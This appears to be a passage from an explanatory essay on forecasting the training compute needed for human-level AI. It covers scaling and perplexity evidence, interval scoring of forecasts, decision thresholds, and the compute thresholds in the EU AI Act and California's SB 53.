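| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
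| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | More new abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki stressed that it hadn't been obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. So even if we know our exact position on this scale, we don't know how far we are from human-level AI. The same applies to the future, as the last row shows.

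Converting a fall in loss into orders of magnitude of compute is also hard, because the result depends on the irreducible loss, the part that remains because some of the code is inherently unpredictable. In the scaling law used by Barnett and Besiroglu, a tenfold reduction in the rest of the loss takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore took about 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and about 2.4 if it is 0.65. Both figures are rough, since researchers fitted that law to a different collection of text.

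The Hindustan Times notes that scores may be hard to compare between companies, which train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thinks loss is a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a comment that loss is a much better measure than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the progress.

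Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, without changing its pre-training loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with publicly downloadable parameters on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models with the same pre-training loss, scores rose about half as fast as the best scores among all these models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading closed models.

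If it does, a level of pre-training compute that looks insufficient today may prove sufficient once developers learn to use it better. Forecasters then shouldn't set the probability of a level to zero as soon as the first model trained with that much compute disappoints. A gradual discount like Cotra's, in which the most recently reached levels keep most of their probability, works better.

### Near, already met or far off?

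In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the same index, with a score of 166. The model set a record in mathematics but lagged behind a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, in software engineering. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but worse in many practical respects, and he kept using an Anthropic model for most purposes. One user's preference is weak evidence, but together with Epoch's scores it suggests that the leading systems don't yet meet Davidson's definition, which requires professional performance at practically all cognitive tasks.

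The results in mathematics make it harder to argue that the requirement is many orders of magnitude away. But a computer can often check a proof or a cyberattack quickly, so a model can get feedback after a short attempt, and we would expect early success on such tasks under both Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses. The hypotheses differ about tasks such as running a research programme, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. Success at those tasks would favour the lower-compute hypotheses much more strongly.

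The distance can also be estimated from the spread of human ability. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves a model by slightly more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. For example, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The essay gives this figure very large error bars, and a comparison based on human brain size and IQ gives two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude.

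In a profession of two million people, the best is about five standard deviations above the median. If AI improves by 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, going from matching the median professional to matching the best takes about four orders of magnitude. That is three and a half years at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which Redwood Research takes as the recent rate of progress. If AI improves by two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, the same step takes 0.8 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore reach "human-level" AI in one sense and still be several orders of magnitude short of it in another.

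Whether a level has failed thus depends on the target. GPT-3.5 was already enough for fluent conversation, so nothing is left to estimate for that target. OpenAI describes the abilities that appeared below a log-perplexity of 0.8 as transformative, but Cotra meant a rise in world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. No system has met her definition, but growth is a slow test because companies need time to put a new system to work and growth figures arrive later still. The absence of 30% growth is therefore good evidence against the levels that developers reached several years ago but weak evidence against those they reached in 2026. Davidson's target concerns what a system can do, so researchers can test a new model against it within weeks.

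Forecasters who agree about the failures so far can still disagree about what comes next. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year, developers are now about nine orders of magnitude above the largest runs of 2020. The next three orders originally had a 23% chance of containing the requirement in the simplified version of Cotra's distribution, and a 30% chance on Kokotajlo's minimum figures. After both forecasters remove the first nine orders and renormalise, Cotra's figure rises to 31% and Kokotajlo's to 60%. The gap grows from 7 percentage points to 29 because Kokotajlo had put more probability on the levels that failed and less on those above the twelfth order.

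The published dates are similarly far apart. Hobbhahn's 2023 estimate was 2030 or earlier, which allows only about four more orders of magnitude at Redwood Research's rate. Cotra's 2022 update left a 40% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2050 or never. According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki thought in November 2026 that AI-driven research could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He was forecasting faster progress up the range, which would shorten the wait but not change how much compute human-level AI requires in 2020 terms.

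## For which questions is the range narrow enough to help?

A forecaster who gives a range of 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP is less likely to be wrong than one who gives 1e30 to 1e32, but the wider range is less useful for planning. How much accuracy to give up for precision depends on the decision the estimate will inform.

### Being right and being useful

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied how people make this trade. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), they asked participants in three studies to rank estimates by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) describes one of the questions, how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, along with the correct answer, 159. 90% of them preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the correct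 answer.

The rule that fitted such rankings adds two penalties. The first is for error, measured relative to the precision the estimate claims. If t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width, this error is |t − m| / g. The second penalty is for width. A simple rule of this form is

total penalty = |t − m| / g + a × ln(g),

where a is the weight a person puts on precision. The narrow estimate has an error of 14/10 = 1.4 and the wide one an error of 16/250 = 0.06, but the wide one is 25 times as wide. Under this rule, anyone whose a is above about 0.4 prefers the narrow miss.

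Other people may weigh the two differently. In *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, Isengildina and Mattos (2015) measured how much users would pay for price forecasts. The users cared most about how often the ranges contained the true price, then about width, and least about relative error. Someone who relies on forecasts repeatedly may have more reason to care about the hit rate than someone judging a single near miss.

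Neither result shows which estimate is better to act on. Suppose an organiser has to put out one chair for each UN member. If she uses the narrow estimate and puts out 150, nine delegates have to stand. If she uses the top of the wide estimate and puts out 300, everyone has a seat and 141 chairs are empty. Which estimate is better for her depends on whether empty chairs or standing delegates would be worse.

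### A score for width and misses

Statisticians have a standard way to weigh width against error, the interval score, which goes back to Robert Winkler's work in 1972. For a range from l to u that a forecaster expects to contain the true value with probability 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the range),

where the distance is zero if the true value lies inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the range costs as much as ten units of width.

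Forecasters get their best expected interval score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, call scoring rules with this property proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of her interval by a small amount. Her penalty for width grows by that amount, but her penalty for missing the true value shrinks by 2/α times as much if the value lies higher still. The two changes balance on average when the probability of a higher value is α/2, which for an 80% interval puts the upper end at her 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at her 10th.

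For example, a forecaster with a log-uniform belief over 20 orders of magnitude should report the middle 16 as her 80% interval, for an expected score of 18. Reporting only the middle 10 to look better informed would worsen the expected score to 22.5, and reporting all 20 to be safe would worsen it to 20.

Now suppose one forecaster gives 1e30 to 1e32 FLOP as an 80% interval for the training requirement. Another gives 1e29 to 1e41, roughly the middle 80% of the simplified version of Cotra's distribution. Their scores, in orders of magnitude, depend on the true requirement:

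| True requirement (FLOP) | Score of the narrow range | Score of the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 1e31 | 2 | 12 |
| 1e33 | 12 | 12 |
| 1e34 | 22 | 12 |
| 1e38 | 62 | 12 |

The two ranges tie at 1e33, where the narrow range is too low by a factor of ten, and the wide range scores better above that. The narrow range is ten orders of magnitude narrower, which offsets the penalty for missing by one order. If both forecasters had claimed 95% confidence, the penalty for each order outside the range would have been 40 instead of 10, and the narrower width would have offset a miss of only a quarter of an order.

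This comparison works only on a logarithmic scale. If the true requirement were 1e35 FLOP and we scored both ranges in plain FLOP, the narrow range would get about 1e36 and the wide one 1e41. The narrow range would score better by a factor of 100,000, even though it missed the requirement by three orders of magnitude, because nearly all of the wide range's width in FLOP lies in its top order of magnitude.

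The interval score penalizes a miss according to how far the true value lies outside the range, so near misses add little to it. Some other methods penalize near misses more heavily. A TU Delft course on expert judgment gives three experts' 90% intervals for five questions about Dutch eating habits. Four of Expert 1's five narrow ranges missed by small amounts, while only one of Expert 2's wide ranges missed, but by a lot. The course scores the experts on statistical accuracy, which measures how well their stated probabilities match how often the answers fell where they expected. Expert 1 gets just 0.002, compared with 0.61 for Expert 2. On the interval score, where lower is better, Expert 1 totals 215 and Expert 2 totals 386. Expert 3, whose ranges were of middling width, does best with 161.

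A miss of half an order of magnitude amounts to about half a year of growth in effective compute at Epoch AI's rate. That hardly matters to someone planning for the 2040s, but it could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether its next training run will be large enough.

Gneiting has applied the interval score to short-range wind speed forecasts, where the true value soon becomes known and forecasters can build up a record. Forecasters will observe the compute needed to train human-level AI at most once, and only after somebody has built it. People who have to decide before then need a test that doesn't depend on knowing the true value.

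### A test for decisions

A range is narrow enough for a decision if no value inside it would change the choice. Carlsmith's range for matching the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is narrow enough to judge whether the supercomputer Fugaku is fast enough to run such a system. Fugaku performs 4e17 FLOP/s, which is above the whole range, though it would also need the right software and enough memory. The range is too wide to judge whether one Nvidia V100 chip would be fast enough, because the chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, which falls inside the range. It is also too wide to show how many copies Fugaku could run at once, which could be anywhere from 4 to 40,000.

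Since the true value may lie outside a range, most decisions depend on a probability instead. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%, which is the cost divided by the loss. The range is narrow enough for such a decision if the probability it implies is clearly above or below that threshold. Karnofsky makes this kind of judgement when he uses the biological figures as bounds.

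Suppose the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, and developers gain half an order a year. In ten years they cover five orders, so the chance that they reach the requirement is 5/20, or 25%. If reaching the requirement would lead to the loss, that is five times the 5% threshold for the $1 million precaution. The chance would fall to 5% only if the range spanned 100 orders, so whether it spans 15 or 30 makes little difference to someone considering this precaution.

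The growth rate matters more. The table keeps the same 20 orders but uses other rates from the discussion of dates:

| Orders gained per year | Chance within ten years | Chance in any one two-year period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (spending grows only as fast as the economy) | 7% | 1.4% |
| 0.38 (Cotra's factors) | 19% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| 1.03 (Epoch's factors) | 52% | 10% |

The precaution with a 5% threshold is worth taking in every row. A more expensive precaution, with a 30% threshold, is worth taking only in the last row. Someone considering that precaution would learn more from better data on growth than from a slightly narrower range for the requirement.

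Suppose a government can fund an emergency programme for only two years and must choose them in advance. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, every two-year period until developers reach the end of the range has the same 5% chance of including the arrival of human-level AI, so the range gives no reason to prefer one period to another. A single period would have a 50% chance only if the range were two orders wide, and the government would also need to know the growth rate to convert those orders into dates. It would do better to start the programme when something observable happens, such as a training run above a certain size or a model passing a certain test.

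Research can still be worth paying for when the range is already narrow enough to justify the precaution. Taking the precaution now costs $1 million. Someone who could first find out whether developers will reach the requirement within ten years would take it only if the answer were yes. The chance of that is 25%, so the expected cost would be $250,000. Knowing the answer would therefore be worth up to $750,000.

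### When one order of magnitude matters

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives that figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

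The tenfold difference between the two thresholds matters in practice. GPT-4, at about 2e25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4e25, are above the European threshold but below the Californian one. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to rise from the first threshold to the second.

Legislators can't choose between thresholds of 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP using only a range for the compute that human-level AI requires. If the requirement were log-uniform from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, there would be a 6% chance that it is below 1e25 and a 12% chance that it is below 1e26. Legislators would need some other reason to think that this six-point difference matters.

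Cotra's figures also assume 2020 algorithms, whereas the laws count the operations a developer actually uses. A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, and about 7e28 if they improve threefold. The laws also have a different target. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon could contribute to such harm without matching people at most other tasks.

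Legislators instead relied on what the most advanced models use and on what developers can know in advance. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute before training and so should know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists.

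California's law states similar aims. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier of AI development. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. In the law's opening findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed, so the threshold doesn't mark the point below which models are safe.

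Both laws also use criteria other than compute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. In California, developers who meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, according to a committee analysis for the State Assembly. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

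A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in 2027 developers could match a 2025 model trained with 1e26 FLOP using only about 1.1e25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. And as training runs grow, more models that are no longer at the frontier exceed the threshold. Raising it would exclude those models, but also more of the efficient ones. Reviewing it every year helps keep it near the frontier, but no single threshold can exclude all the models behind the frontier and still cover the efficient ones.

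### Two opposite errors

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a mistake he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which someone notices that a forecast could be wrong, concludes that the future is uncertain, and carries on as if nothing unusual will happen. In the example with 20 orders of magnitude, ignoring the precaution with a 5% threshold makes sense only for someone more than 95% sure that the requirement isn't in the five orders covered over the next ten years. The wide range doesn't support nearly that much confidence. It gives a 25% chance of reaching the requirement in that time, and doubling the range to 40 orders would still leave a 12.5% chance, well above the threshold.

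Uncertainty is also no reason to expect human-level AI soon. The same range of 20 orders of magnitude gives a 75% chance that developers won't reach the required compute within ten years. Someone who would lose a lot by preparing too early should take that figure as seriously as someone considering an easy precaution takes the 25% chance that developers will reach it.

The opposite error is to assume that any range reflects knowledge. In their 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time, and no participant reached 95%. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach it. Experts may not be much better. In a study they cite, business managers gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries, and 38% to 58% of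 those ranges contained the answer.

People seem to choose a width that shows roughly how far off they expect to be, rather than one that is nearly certain to contain the truth. When participants in another of the experiments could choose their own precision, the typical distance from the middle of the range to the true value was 0.7 times the width. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, a range of five orders of magnitude, without stating a probability. If its author chose the width in the same way, the typical error would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude, enough to put the true requirement one order outside the range.

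Overconfidence in these ranges matters most for decisions that depend on a narrow range. A planner who is certain the true value lies between 1e30 and 1e35, and thinks each of the five orders of magnitude equally likely, gives each one a 20% chance. If such ranges contain the true value only 45% of the time, each gets 9%. A precaution against one of them that is worth taking only if its chance is at least 15% looks justified at 20% but not at 9%. The planner also has to assign the other 55% to values outside the range, which the first calculation excluded.

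One way to judge how far to trust someone's ranges is to test them on questions whose answers are already known. The method that TU Delft teaches gives each expert a weight proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. In one example, the expert with the narrowest ranges gets a weight of less than 0.01% because those ranges were so often wrong. Of the two accurate experts, the more informative one gets 57% and the other 43%.

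Compute forecasters could take a similar test by estimating the training compute of existing systems, including the chess and Go programs that Barnett and Besiroglu suggest as test cases. They would have to give their ranges without looking up the answers, though specialists may already know them. A good record would show that a forecaster can judge the compute needed for tasks with quick, clear results. It would be weaker evidence about human-level AI, because Cotra is most uncertain about tasks whose results may take years to appear.
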